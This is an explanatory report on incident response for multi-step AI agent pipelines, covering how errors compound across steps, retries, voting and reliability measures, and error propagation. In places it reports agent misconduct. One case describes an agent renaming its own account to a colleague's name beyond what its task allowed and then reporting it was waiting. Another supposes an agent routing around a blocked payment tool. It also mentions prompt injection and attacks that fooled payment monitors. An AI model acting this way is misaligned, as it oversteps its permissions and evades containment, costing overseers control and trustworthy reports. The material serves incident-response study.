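# Incident response for AI agent pipelines: how errors compound across steps and what a protocol must add to IT practice

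## What an agent pipeline is and what IT incident response already provides

Incident response is the organised work of noticing that a computer system has gone wrong, limiting the damage, restoring normal operation and learning from the event. Organisations have long practised it on servers, networks and ordinary software. They now also need it for systems in which a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, carries out business tasks by looking up records, making decisions, sending messages and moving money. Such a task usually takes many steps, and later steps depend on earlier ones. Small error rates therefore compound, and an early mistake can reach a payment system or another company's database before anyone notices it.

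### Agents, harnesses and runs

An agent is a language model that chooses and carries out actions through software tools. *AIR* (Xiao, Sun and Chen, 2026), a study of incident response inside agents, describes the basic cycle, in which the model produces a plan, invokes a tool and receives an observation that informs the next plan. The standard ISO/IEC 22989, quoted in the Japan AI Safety Institute's *Approach Book for AI Incident Response* (2026), defines an agent more broadly as any automated entity that senses and responds to its environment and acts to achieve its goals. The narrower definition is more useful here because a thermostat comes close to meeting the broader one.

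The model only produces text. The harness, which is the ordinary software around the model, does everything else. It builds the model's input, calls its tools, keeps its state and schedules its steps. When an agent "fetches an order", the model writes a request in a fixed format, and the harness runs the database query and puts the result into the model's next input. Because the harness is a normal program, with version numbers, logs and a process that an engineer can stop, responders can apply much of what IT teams already know to it unchanged.

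An agent pipeline is a task split into steps that one or more agents carry out, each step using the results of earlier ones. A single step may take several cycles of planning, tool use and observation. The running example in this report is an invented online shop. Its refund pipeline handles 1,000 requests a day, each in ten steps, and nobody approves individual refunds.

| Step | Work | Effect outside the pipeline |
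|---|---|---|
| 1 | Read the customer's request | None |
| 2 | Fetch the order | None |
| 3 | Apply the refund policy | None |
| 4 | Calculate the amount | None |
| 5 | Look for an earlier refund on the same order | None |
| 6 | Check the account for signs of fraud | None |
| 7 | Prepare the payment instruction | None |
| 8 | Pay the customer | Money leaves the shop's account |
| 9 | Send the customer an email | A message reaches the customer |
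| 10 | Update the ledger | The shop's accounts change |

A run is one execution of the pipeline, from request to final result. The shop therefore has 1,000 runs a day, or about 42 an hour if requests arrive evenly. A run's trajectory is the full record of its inputs, decisions, tool calls and observations, in order.

Suppose the policy allows returns within 30 days, but the agent applies a limit of 60 in step 3. A customer who sent back shoes after 45 days gets an approval. Steps 4 to 10 then work properly. The amount matches the order, the bank accepts the payment, the email is polite and the ledger agrees with the bank statement. Only someone who compares step 3 of the trajectory with the policy would see the mistake.

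### The standard phases

*Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025) sets out the current guidance of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST published it in April 2025 as Special Publication 800-61 Revision 3, replacing the 2012 edition.

The guidance separates events from incidents. An event is any observable occurrence that involves computing assets, and an adverse event is one with a negative consequence, whatever the cause. Nelson and colleagues take their definition of an incident from a 2014 US federal law, which describes it as an occurrence that jeopardises, "without lawful authority", the integrity, confidentiality or availability of information or of an information system, or that violates law, security policy or acceptable use policy. All seven of their examples involve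 an attacker.

The shoe refund fits this definition badly. The shop had authorised the agent to pay refunds, nobody broke in, and the payment system stayed available. The case fits better with a distinction Kumakaw makes in *Expect the unexpected*, a set of slides from Google's Trust & Safety team: cybersecurity incidents concern the confidentiality, integrity and availability of a system, while AI incidents concern the output and logic of a model. If an organisation copies the NIST definition into its agent protocol without adding to it, its staff may debate whether they have an incident at all.

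The 2012 edition drew incident response as a circle of four phases: preparation; detection and analysis; containment, eradication and recovery; and post-incident activity. Nelson and colleagues explain that incidents were relatively rare then and that teams usually finished responding within a day or two. Recovery now often takes weeks or months, and organisations often need to share lessons before it ends. Revision 3 therefore organises the work under the six functions of NIST's general Cybersecurity Framework, although the older phases still map onto them. The table sorts the same material by a response team's tasks.

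| Task | NIST function | What the team does |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation | Govern, Identify, Protect | Writes the policy, decides who may shut systems down, prepares playbooks and backups |
| Detection | Detect | Monitors systems, combines logs from several sources, declares an incident when events meet set criteria |
| Severity | Respond | Ranks the incident by factors such as the importance of the asset, the effect on service and data, and recoverability |
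| Containment | Respond | Stops the incident from expanding, then removes whatever would let it continue |
| Recovery | Recover | Restores systems from clean backups, checks them, declares the end on set criteria |
| Review | Identify (the Improvement category) | Passes lessons to all the other functions, during the incident as well as afterwards |

Much of this carries over directly to the refund pipeline. Nelson and colleagues advise against handling incidents in order of arrival, because resources are limited. They recommend automating some containment, such as halting an infected container, while ensuring that human handlers can still select and perform containment actions themselves. They also suggest classifying each containment measure by how long it may stay in place, as an emergency workaround (hours), a temporary workaround (perhaps two weeks) or a permanent solution. They acknowledge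 that returning to normal quickly conflicts with investigating thoroughly, and no procedure removes that conflict.

Revision 3 leaves the response procedure to playbooks, which are lists of actionable steps for particular situations. Nelson and colleagues judged that the details of response change too often, and vary too much between technologies and organisations, for a single static publication. Revision 3 therefore has no playbook for the refund pipeline, but it provides a structure into which a team that runs agents can fit its own.

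### Roles and the blameless review

For the organisation of people during an incident, the usual reference is Google's published practice. As Google's *Incident Management Guide* explains, the company adapted the Incident Command System, a US standard for emergencies such as wildfires and earthquakes. Google's *Managing Incidents*, a chapter of its book on site reliability engineering (the discipline of keeping large online services running), describes four roles:

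- The incident commander holds the overall picture, assigns the work, and keeps every role that he or she has not delegated.
- The operations lead works on the system, and the operations team should be the only group that modifies it.
- The communication lead sends regular updates to the team and to everyone with a stake in the outcome.
- The planning lead deals with longer-term matters such as handovers, and tracks how the system has departed from its normal state so that the team can later put it back.

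The chapter illustrates the need for these roles with an invented outage. An engineer, Mary, works alone on a service that is failing in one datacentre after another. A colleague, Malcolm, deploys a change without telling her, and the servers restart with it and crash. Google calls this kind of uncoordinated change freelancing, and its remedy is mostly organisational. One commander leads the response, only one team changes the system, and everybody can read what others have tried in one live document.

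Google also advises declaring an incident early, since closing a small one is easier than organising a response hours into a large one. The chapter says any one of three conditions is enough: the problem needs a second team, customers can see the outage, or an hour of concentrated analysis has not solved it. The refund pipeline would run about 42 more times in that hour. More seriously, the shoe refund meets none of the conditions. There is no outage, and nobody has started an analysis.

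After recovery, the team writes a review, which Google calls a postmortem. Google's *Postmortem Culture* says the review should cover the incident, its impact, the actions taken, the root causes and the follow-up work meant to prevent a recurrence. The review is blameless, meaning it looks for contributing causes without indicting any person or team. The writer assumes that everyone involved had good intentions and did the right thing with the information they had. Google traces this principle to healthcare and avionics, where mistakes can kill, and defends it on the grounds that people who fear punishment stop reporting problems.

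Teams at Google agree in advance on what triggers a review. Common triggers are downtime beyond a threshold, any data loss, intervention by the on-call engineer, slow resolution, and a monitoring failure, which usually means a person discovered the incident manually. The monitoring trigger is most likely to prompt a review of a wrong refund, because an accountant or a customer may well be the first to report it.

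### Four assumptions that an agent can break

NIST and Google don't list the assumptions behind these methods, but their examples and order of work imply four of them. *When the Playbook Breaks* (Meghnagi, Ciccarelli et al., 2026), an article for the Cloud Security Alliance (an industry body), lists an overlapping set: that systems behave deterministically, that a patch can fix vulnerabilities, and that evidence is in familiar places such as system logs.

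Ordinary IT incident response relies on faults showing up as errors or outages, but an agent can do the wrong thing through a call that succeeds. Meghnagi and colleagues give a security example in which an attacker manipulates a customer chatbot into revealing another user's data, and the network registers another request with response code 200, the code for success. The shoe refund also looks normal to the bank.

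*Establish incident response and post-mortem processes*, a Microsoft training unit on systems with several agents, uses an invented case to show how well the ordinary process works when a fault does surface. A pricing agent receives a new model that writes overlong explanations. The text is cut off when it exceeds the available space, which corrupts the format of the price, and the payment service rejects the non-numeric value with 503 errors. About 1,450 customers meet errors over 43 minutes. Monitoring detects the drop in completed checkouts within two minutes, an engineer finds the cause in 18, and a rollback takes less than five. Although one agent's error has passed into a later step, standard roles, alerts and rollback can handle it because the corrupted price is no longer a number. If the agent had produced a wrong price in the right format, the payment service would not have rejected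 it as non-numeric.

Engineers also expect the same input to reproduce the fault, which is how they find the cause and confirm a repair. A language model can give different outputs for identical input, so a second run of the shoe refund may come out right. The Coalition for Secure AI's *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025) therefore treats the model's raw output, along with the prompts and parameters that led to it, as evidence to preserve. Meghnagi and colleagues also say investigators should reconstruct events from the logs rather than rely on rerunning the system.

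In Google's story, Mary soon reverts the servers to the previous release, on the assumption that it is safe to return to. This does not help her, but it does not make things worse. With an agent, reverting the harness restores the code but does not reverse the payments made in step 8, and a saved copy of the agent's state may already contain the wrong decision. Nelson and colleagues tell teams to check backups for corruption and signs of compromise before using them, but a stored decision that is merely wrong would pass both checks. Xiao and colleagues point out that effects outside the agent also accumulate across steps and tools, which complicates both containment and recovery.

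The remaining assumption is that the failing component does not choose new actions. A crashed server stays crashed while engineers examine it. But if responders block the payment tool, an agent that still has a refund to complete may try another route, such as store credit. Xiao and colleagues observe that agents continually produce new plans, which bring new kinds of failure. Google's rule that only the operations team modifies the system does not hold while such an agent is running.

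Security teams have always faced opponents who react, so an agent that reacts is only partly new to them. Nelson and colleagues warn that an intruder left in place for observation may extend his access. A team's aim with an intruder is to expel him, but the refund agent holds valid credentials and is pursuing a task that the shop gave it, so its next action is harder to tell from normal work.

### Published guidance on AI incidents

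Since mid-2025 several bodies have extended incident response to AI. Most of their guidance starts from an attack.

The *GenAI Incident Response Guide 1.0* (2025) from OWASP, a non-profit organisation for software security, is written for security practitioners and does not require deep knowledge of generative AI. Its opening cases include an exploit against Microsoft Copilot, a data leak through OpenAI's Operator agent, and an Air Canada chatbot that misled a customer by error, with no attacker involved. The guide organises its diagnostic criteria by layer of the technology stack, which helps a team find the faulty component. But if an error enters at step 3 and becomes visible after step 8, the team also has to locate it in the sequence of steps.

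The framework from the Coalition for Secure AI, a project of the standards consortium OASIS Open, is more detailed. It maps AI-specific tasks to the NIST functions and distinguishes incidents in data, models, deployment, infrastructure and user interaction. One deployment category, "Rogue Agentic AI", covers agents that take unexpected actions, such as closing a curtain because the user said thanks. The coalition's monitoring guidance for agents covers multi-step decisions, tool calls and retries, with an identifier that links activity across sessions and systems. Its containment advice for agents is to disable tools, tighten authorisation and check that each agent has only the access it needs.

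These measures would also help with an honest mistake, but the framework directs them mainly at attacks. It lists the logging of agent workflows as a way to detect malicious tool chaining, unauthorised data access and misuse of plugins. All six of its sample playbooks concern attacks, such as poisoned training data, injected prompts and false entries planted in an agent's memory. A responder investigating a wrong refund that no attacker caused would find a good list of things to log but little help in tracing the error from one step to the next.

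Meghnagi and colleagues come closer to the problem, although they define an AI security incident as a compromise through AI-specific attack vectors. They argue that when activity passes through several agents and tools, investigators can't see the causal chain in logs of single events. They recommend distributed tracing, which links related actions into one end-to-end record through a common identifier. They also say investigators should ask what was reachable from the affected session, including downstream systems that relied on the model's output, as well as what the attacker did. The same question fits the refund pipeline well when the cause is an error instead of an attacker.

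The Japan AI Safety Institute has the broadest definition of an AI incident: any behaviour that departs unexpectedly from ethical norms or safety standards and exceeds the risk tolerance of society or an organisation. No attacker is necessary. The institute says that SP 800-61 Revision 3 was not written with AI in mind, and proposes adding observability, the extent to which a team can see what the system is doing and why, and controllability, the extent to which it can stop one part without stopping everything. It also notes that after an agent completes a long task, it is hard to establish at which stage the erroneous decision occurred and which dependencies contributed to it. The institute's document is conceptual and leaves implementation guides and procedures to future publications. Its one scenario with an agent, an unauthorised night shipment from a warehouse, again begins with an attack,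 through instructions hidden in a report that the agent reads.

AIR, built by Xiao and colleagues, is a working system rather than guidance. After each tool call, it checks the state of the environment against plain-language rules. If it finds an incident, it directs the agent to contain the damage, restore a safe state and end the task. It then writes a new rule to block similar plans in later runs. In tests on three types of agent (those that write code, act in physical or simulated environments, and operate a computer), the success rates for detection, remediation and prevention of recurrence all exceeded 90%. AIR follows an agent through its steps, but each rule applies to a particular tool and checks for a condition that a person or another model described beforehand. It would catch the shoe refund only if a rule told it to compare the return date with the 30-day limit.

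## Calculating end-to-end success from per-step reliability

The refund pipeline can make wrong payments every day even if each of its ten steps nearly always works. Anyone writing a protocol for it needs to know roughly how many runs will fail, how many of those failures will look like successes, and which changes would prevent the most failures. Simple arithmetic gives a first estimate, assuming that errors in different steps are independent. Experiments with language models show where that assumption fails.

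### The product rule

Per-step reliability, p, is the probability that a step comes out right, given correct inputs. End-to-end success, S, is the probability that a whole run ends with the correct result and no forbidden action. Suppose that a run has n equally reliable steps and that a single error spoils the result. Suppose also that the steps are independent, meaning that an error in one makes an error in another neither more nor less likely. Two steps then both succeed with probability p × p, three with p × p × p, and all n with

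S = p^n

If each refund step is 98% reliable, S is 0.98^10, or 0.817. Of the shop's 1,000 runs a day, about 817 succeed and 183 fail. The 98% is an assumption, and the table shows how quickly the result changes with it.

| Per-step reliability | Success over 10 steps | Over 50 steps | Over 100 steps | Failed refund runs per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 34.9% | 0.5% | under 0.01% | 651 |
| 95% | 59.9% | 7.7% | 0.6% | 401 |
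| 98% | 81.7% | 36.4% | 13.3% | 183 |
| 99% | 90.4% | 60.5% | 36.6% | 96 |
| 99.9% | 99.0% | 95.1% | 90.5% | 10 |

*The Six Sigma Agent* (Patel, Surendira and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the software company Lyzr, uses the same rule to argue that companies should expect individual model calls to fail and design the system to handle those failures, instead of waiting for a better model.

A team that starts from a target can turn the rule round:

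p = S^(1/n)

For 99% of refunds to end correctly, each of the ten steps must be about 99.9% reliable (0.99^(1/10)). The shop would have to cut its per-step error rate from 2% to 0.1%, a factor of 20. When error rates are small, dividing the acceptable failure rate by the number of steps gives nearly the same answer.

The other way to raise S is to give the model fewer steps. *Less Is More* (Narasimhan, 2026) compared several designs on 20 code-analysis tasks. In one, an agent chose tools and read their results in a loop. In another, the model filled in a form with fixed fields, and ordinary code turned the form into a query. With Qwen 2.5 72B, the form gave the correct result in 58% of trials and the agent loop in 25%. The models were fairly old, and Narasimhan limits the claim to domains with formal rules, but several refund steps follow such rules. Ordinary code could fetch the order, calculate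 the amount, look for earlier refunds, prepare the payment, send it and update the ledger, leaving the model four steps. If that code almost never fails, end-to-end success is about 0.98^4, or 92.2%, and 78 runs fail each day instead of 183.

Suppose the shop keeps the original ten steps and adds a final check that catches 90% of failed runs. The check flags about 165 of the 183 daily failures. The other 18, or roughly 550 a month, are silent failures, which end wrongly but are reported by the harness as successes. They are among the roughly 835 runs reported as successes each day, so an auditor picking from those at random would open about 46 files for each silent failure found.

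The timing of the check also matters. After step 10 the money has already gone, so the check can only identify which payments the shop needs to recover. A check between steps 7 and 8 could still prevent the payment. By then about 132 runs contain an error, and a check of the same quality would stop 119 of them, but it would miss any errors in the last three steps.

### Checks and retries

A check after each step gives the agent a chance to try again. A step can then end correctly in two ways. It can work the first time, with probability p, or it can go wrong and recover. Recovery requires the check to catch the error, which happens for a share c of errors, and the retry to succeed, which it does with probability s. Per-step reliability becomes

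p + (1 − p)cs

With p = 0.98, c = 0.9 and s = 0.98, each step is 99.76% reliable and a ten-step run succeeds 97.7% of the time. The shop has 23 failed runs a day instead of 183. If only half the retries succeed (s = 0.5), the success rate for ten steps falls to 89.5%, and 105 runs fail each day.

Better retries alone can't get the shop to 99%, because even if every retry succeeded, the errors the check misses would limit end-to-end success to 98.0%. To reach 99%, the product of c and s must be about 0.95. If the check and the retry were equally reliable, each would have to work about 97.5% of the time.

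False alarms reduce the benefit further. Suppose the check also flags 5% of correct steps, and one in 50 retries of those steps produces a wrong result. Each step then loses about 0.1 percentage points of reliability, which is all the error a step is allowed under a 99% target, and end-to-end success falls from 97.7% to 96.7%. The formula also assumes that retries have no side effects, which is reasonable for steps 1 to 7, but retrying step 8 may pay the customer twice.

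The value of s needs the most scrutiny. A second attempt is probably less reliable than the first, because the same model usually makes it with the same instructions and documents. If an ambiguous policy page led the model to a limit of 60 days, a second reading will probably lead it there again. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026), a study of where errors enter agent runs and which controls reach them, cites figures for SWE-agent, an agent that edits code. With GPT-4 as its model, the agent's edits eventually succeeded 90.5% of the time overall, but only 57.2% after a failed edit.

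Some of that gap may exist because difficult edits tend to fail on every attempt. The reason doesn't affect the formula, because s is the success rate among steps that have already failed once, and a team should measure it on those steps.

When retries often fail, the harness needs a rule for what to do after a second failure. With s = 0.5, most of the 105 daily failures come from errors that the check caught but the retry did not fix. If the harness accepts all second attempts without checking them, all 105 runs continue with an undetected error. If it checks them and stops the run when the check flags another error, about 77 runs stop visibly and 28 continue with an undetected error, assuming the check works as well on second attempts as on first ones.

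Similarly, a second check helps less when it tends to miss the same errors as the first. Wang and colleagues write the probability that both checks miss an error as the first check's miss rate multiplied by the second's miss rate on the errors the first missed. Two independent checks that each miss 10% of failures would together miss 1%, reducing the 18 silent failures a day to about two. But if both checks read the same faulty summary of the refund policy, the second might miss 60% of what the first missed, leaving about 11.

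Wang and colleagues describe a study of AI monitors that approve payments. Every reliable way of fooling the monitors depended on a source of evidence that they shared. At the same level of safety, a rule that counted independent sources blocked 0.9% of correct payments, while the best rule that counted the monitors' votes blocked 7.4%. In the refund pipeline, a second check should therefore read the policy and the order record directly, even if it uses the same model as the first check.

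### Voting and the million-step experiment

A pipeline can also collect several answers to the same step and take a vote. Patel and colleagues calculate that if five models each err 5% of the time, the majority errs about 0.11% of the time. They assume that calls with different random seeds make independent errors, though they also analyse correlated errors. A small amount of correlation can undo most of the gain. If the wording of a policy misleads every model in 1% of cases, the vote will be wrong in at least 1% of cases, however many models vote.

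*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) reports using voting to solve the Towers of Hanoi without a mistake. In this puzzle, a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. A model that errs once in a thousand moves would make about a thousand errors, and by the product rule, it would have practically no chance of a perfect run.

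Meyerson and colleagues made each move a separate call to the model. Each call included the overall strategy, the current position of the disks and the previous move, but not the earlier moves. The system collected answers until one had three more votes than any other. It discarded answers that were in the wrong format or ran beyond 750 tokens (fragments of words), because the researchers had found that such answers were wrong more often. With gpt-4.1-mini, a fairly small model without special training in reasoning, the system finished the puzzle without an error.

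The mathematics resembles a betting game in which one side wins by getting k points ahead. If a single answer is correct with probability p, and all wrong answers agree on the same alternative, the vote selects the correct answer with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

With p = 0.999 and a lead of three votes, the chance of a wrong move is about one in a billion, and the whole run succeeds about 99.9% of the time. In theory, the same vote would raise the refund pipeline's success rate from 81.7% to 99.99%.

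The puzzle suits this method unusually well, though. The prompt supplied the strategy, so the model only had to carry it out. Each move had one known correct answer, so the researchers could measure the error rate on a sample and choose the size of the lead before paying for the full run. Everything the model needed fit in a few lines, and outvoted wrong answers had no effect on the disks.

Even under these conditions, the errors were not fully independent. If they had been, at most one or two moves would have received wrong answers in both of the first two votes. The actual number was much higher, especially when the software repaired badly formatted answers instead of discarding them. One move needed 18 rounds of voting, and there was no obvious reason why.

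Voting helps only if the correct answer is the most likely one. Calculating a refund amount is much like moving a disk, because one answer is correct and repeated attempts will mostly agree on it. Voting may not help when the model has to apply an unclear policy. If it reads an ambiguous clause correctly 40% of the time, voting until one answer leads by three lowers that to 23%. Meyerson and colleagues leave open how many important tasks can be split into steps small and clear enough for the method.

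### When one error makes the next more likely

Correlation between steps can also raise the end-to-end success rate. Suppose each of the ten refund steps goes wrong in 2% of runs. The pipeline succeeds in 98% of runs if all the errors fall in the same runs, and in 80% if no run contains more than one error. The product rule's 81.7% is close to the lower limit, so it is a cautious estimate for a ten-step pipeline, provided that the 2% is right for every step.

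Real failures probably cluster to some extent, because some requests are harder than others. Suppose 900 of the day's requests are simple, with each step 99.9% reliable, and 100 involve vouchers or partial returns, with each step only about 81% reliable. The average is still 98% per step, but about 97 runs fail instead of 183, and 88 of them come from the 100 difficult requests. A shop that knew this, and not just the average, could send those requests to a person and leave the rest to the agent.

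A more serious problem arises if reliability falls during the run. Wang and colleagues give a more general product rule that allows for this. It multiplies, across all steps, one minus the probability that the run fails at that step given that it has not failed before. This rule holds however the steps depend on one another, but a team has to measure the failure rate at step 50 and can't assume it matches the rate at step 1.

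*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) reports an experiment on whether per-step reliability stays constant. The researchers gave models a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. In each turn, a model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The task required no outside knowledge or planning. The researchers tested Qwen3 and Gemma3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and told them to answer without writing out any reasoning.

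All but the two smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn. Yet within 15 turns, even the best model, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half its runs. If its error rate were constant, its reliability would be no more than about 95.5% per turn, well below its first-turn performance. Accuracy on individual turns did decline as the runs went on.

Accuracy might have declined because the input grew longer, or because the model's earlier mistakes made further mistakes more likely. To separate the two causes, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's past answers with artificial ones that contained a chosen share of errors, and measured accuracy at turn 100. With an error-free history, very large models such as Kimi-K2 and DeepSeek-V3 remained almost perfect, so length alone had little effect on them. As the share of errors in the history rose, their accuracy fell.

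The researchers call this self-conditioning. They suggest it happens because language models learn to produce the most likely continuation of a text, and a text full of mistakes is likely to continue with another mistake. Larger models were no less prone to it.

By contrast, the Qwen3 "thinking" models, which are trained to work through a problem before answering, kept the same accuracy at turn 100 even when every earlier answer in the history was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest this may be because the training rewards success at the task over a likely continuation, and because the model's earlier reasoning no longer appears in its input. For models without thinking, removing the earlier history also reduced the effect of earlier errors, but asking the models to verify their own answers did not fully remove it.

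Thinking also increased the number of additions a model could complete in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy. GPT-5 completed 2,176, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. Without thinking, DeepSeek-V3 completed at most six.

Newer models do better in these results, but they solve only part of the problem for a pipeline. Sinha and colleagues counted a turn as accurate if the model added the new number correctly, even when the total it started from was already wrong. After one such error, a model with perfect accuracy on every later turn would still report a wrong final total. Similarly, if step 4 of the refund pipeline produces a wrong amount, step 7 may copy it correctly and send the wrong amount to the bank. When a model running without thinking retries a step, the failed attempt should be removed from its input.

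Other evidence points the same way, though the cause is less certain. Wang and colleagues cite an analysis of repeated runs on Toolathlon, a test of tool use. For the same model and task, when one tool call left the usual path, the next was 22.7 percentage points more likely to leave it too. They also cite Vending-Bench, a simulated vending business in which every tested model went off course in some runs, at points unrelated to how full its context window was. They warn that much of the evidence is observational, so a difficult task may have caused both the early mistake and the later one.

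### A model that includes recovery

The product rule counts a run as lost at its first error. In practice an agent may notice a wrong amount two steps later and correct it, or carry it all the way to the bank. Wang and colleagues describe this with three states. A clean run contains no error. A contaminated run holds a wrong plan, belief, file or record that later steps treat as right, but it can still recover. A failed run cannot. At each step the run moves between states with these probabilities:

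| State before the step | Clean after it | Contaminated after it | Failed after it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 1 − q | q | 0 |
| Contaminated | r | 1 − r − b | b |
| Failed | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Here q is the error rate, r the recovery rate and b the rate at which contamination turns into failure. A simple approximation shows how they combine over a long run. A contaminated run eventually either recovers or fails, and the share that fails is b/(r + b). Since errors enter at rate q, the long-run failure rate per step is about

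qb/(r + b)

The approximation works when errors are rare, but it slightly overstates the losses early on because every run starts clean. The second and third columns of the next table use the exact probabilities, with q = 0.02 and b = 0.10.

| Recovery rate r | Runs not failed after 50 steps | Clean runs after 50 steps | Approximate long-run failure rate per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45% | 36% | 2.0% |
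| 0.05 | 57% | 50% | 1.3% |
| 0.25 | 77% | 73% | 0.6% |
| 0.50 | 85% | 83% | 0.3% |

Without recovery, the share of clean runs equals the product rule's result for 50 steps at 98%. With a recovery rate of 0.50, far more runs survive, even though new errors occur just as often. Wang and colleagues get a similar result with q = 0.03 and b = 0.05, as raising r from 0 to 0.25 increases survival after 100 steps from about 0.1 to about 0.6. Their values are illustrative, so a team would need its own measurements before using the model to make predictions.

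The approximation helps a team compare investments. When r = 0.05, either halving the error rate or raising r to 0.20 cuts the long-run failure rate by half. If a better model is expensive or unavailable, finding and correcting errors sooner may be a cheaper way to get the same result.

In the refund pipeline, b is not constant. Steps 1 to 7 have no outside effect, so an error there can do no lasting harm until it leads to a wrong payment at step 8. The useful figure is the number of runs still contaminated when they reach step 8. With an error rate of 2% per step and no recovery, that is 132 runs a day. A recovery rate of 0.05 reduces it only to 114, because there are few steps in which to correct an error. A recovery rate of 0.50 reduces it to 38.

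### What a 50% time horizon leaves out

Public claims about agents often cite a time horizon, a measure associated with METR, an organisation that tests AI models. A model's 50% horizon is the length of task it completes in half of its attempts, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. This is useful for tracking progress, but an operator who pays refunds needs to know what the model can do 99% of the time.

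The product rule can convert a model's horizon at one success rate into its horizon at another. Sinha and colleagues show that if every step has reliability p and no error is ever corrected, the longest task a model completes with success rate s, which is its horizon at s, has about ln(s)/ln(p) steps. The ratio of two horizons for the same model doesn't depend on p, so the 99% horizon is ln(0.99)/ln(0.5), or about 1/69, of the 50% horizon. If task length is measured in time instead of steps, the 50% horizon works like a half-life. Half the runs survive one horizon and a quarter survive two. A hypothetical model with a 50% horizon of 12 hours would have a 99% horizon of about 10 minutes.

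| Required success rate | Share of the 50% horizon | Task length |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 12 hours |
| 80% | about 1/3 | 3 hours 52 minutes |
| 90% | about 1/7 | 1 hour 49 minutes |
| 99% | about 1/69 | 10 minutes |
| 99.9% | about 1/693 | 1 minute |

The conversion depends heavily on the assumption that the failure rate is constant. If the rate grew in proportion to the time already spent, as it might when errors lead to more errors, early failures would be rare and the 99% horizon would be about 1/8 of the 50% horizon. If the model could not handle 2% of requests at all, it would have no 99% horizon, however short the task. The experiments on self-conditioning suggest a 99% horizon longer than 1/69 of the 50% horizon, while the uneven difficulty of real requests suggests a shorter one, so 1/69 is more a reason for caution than a forecast.

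A horizon is also a poor guide to repeated work. If a clerk needs five minutes to process a refund, the 12-hour model would complete 99.5% of such tasks at a constant failure rate. At 1,000 runs a day, about five would fail. That figure would apply only if refunds were as easy for the model, minute for minute, as the tasks in the test. METR's horizon comes from software tasks, and Wang and colleagues caution that benchmarks don't measure task length on a common scale. A horizon also doesn't show whether a failed run stopped with an error message or failed silently.

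### Measured reliability of current agents

An operator can get a more accurate estimate of end-to-end success by running the same task many times. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k is the probability that all of them do. If an agent completes a task in nine out of ten runs, its estimated pass@5 is 100% and its estimated pass^5 is 50%. Pass@k suits a programmer who can generate several solutions and keep the best one, but a shop that sends money on every attempt needs pass^k.

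Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* repeatedly tests 15 agents on two benchmarks: GAIA, which contains general research questions, and τ-bench, which simulates customer service. One of its 12 measures, outcome consistency, is (2p − 1)², where p is here the agent's success rate on a single task over repeated runs. An agent that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, one that succeeds half the time scores 0, and one that succeeds nine times in ten scores 0.64. The 15 agents' average scores range from 0.55 to 0.87. The highest accuracy on the tracker is 80%.

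Princeton researchers found that accuracy rose steadily over 24 months of model development while overall reliability improved only a little. Among the newest models tested, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were more accurate than their predecessors on GAIA but no more reliable. The researchers had not yet tested Claude Opus 4.8. Larger models were often less consistent than smaller ones, which the researchers suggest is because they have more ways of solving a task.

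Agents coped well with technical faults, but some were sensitive to how an instruction was worded. A shop that estimates p from neatly written test requests may therefore overestimate it, because real customers describe the same problem in many ways.

Average accuracy is also a poor guide to how much human review an agent needs. Wang and colleagues cite a study of two systems whose accuracy without human help differed by 0.3 percentage points. To reach a reliability target of 76%, one needed people to review 39.2% of its cases and the other 29.6%.

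Princeton's most relevant finding for the refund pipeline is that incorrect charges and refunds were still the most common violation, even though the newest models broke rules less often overall.

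## How an early error reaches the final result

When the shop pays a refund it should have refused, the money leaves in step 8, but the mistake may date from step 3. An error's origin is the step where it enters a run, and its symptom is the step where it becomes visible. Per-step reliability describes how often errors enter, but a responder also needs to know how they pass undetected through the steps in between, any of which could have exposed them. Researchers have studied this by reading failed runs from start to finish, and by planting a false statement in a pipeline and tracking it.

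### From a stored mistake to an outside effect

In the shoe refund, the 60-day mistake does harm only because it spreads beyond a single output. The harness saves the result of step 3, and the run carries that contaminated state into every later step.

Step 4 depends on whether the refund was approved, not on why. If the harness passes on only the word "approved", the model's input no longer includes the return date and the policy clause, the two facts that could reveal the mistake. A second agent that takes over at step 7 receives only an amount and an account, with no record of where the approval came from. Step 8 then issues the approved payment.

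*The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) describes similar sequences among more than 3,100 runs by GPT-5 and Claude agents. One web agent assumed that a slow page had finished loading and then acted on the wrong person's profile. Another agent missed a "permission denied" error and issued further commands that relied on a change that had never happened. As tasks grew longer, flawed plans and memory failures, such as forgetting an earlier constraint, became the main causes of failure.

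### The renamed colleague

Wang and colleagues at Villanova University, whose three-state model appeared in the previous section, trace one such sequence. The run comes from TheAgentCompany, a test in which agents do office work in a simulated software company. The agent had to use the company chat to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where a code repository was, then copy the repository and start a server.

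The agent was logged into the chat as an administrator. It opened the user administration page and renamed its own account "Alex Turner" instead of searching the directory for Alex. It then sent its question, addressed to Alex, to a different colleague. For the remaining 81 turns, it reported that it was still waiting for a reply. The run ended with nothing copied and the account still under the wrong name.

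The error began when the agent decided to rename an account, which went beyond what the task allowed. The rename changed a record in a shared system, and the message went to the wrong person. Both of the run's outside effects had occurred before the agent began waiting. The contaminated state was the agent's false belief that Alex Turner had received the question, which every later turn reused. Two observations in the log contained evidence of the error, but the agent neither flagged a problem nor changed course.

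An engineer who started reading this log at the end would see an agent waiting for a slow colleague. The obvious repairs, a reminder or a longer time limit, would not have helped. The events that determined the result all happened in roughly the first 17 of the run's 98 actions.

### What 95 failed runs contained

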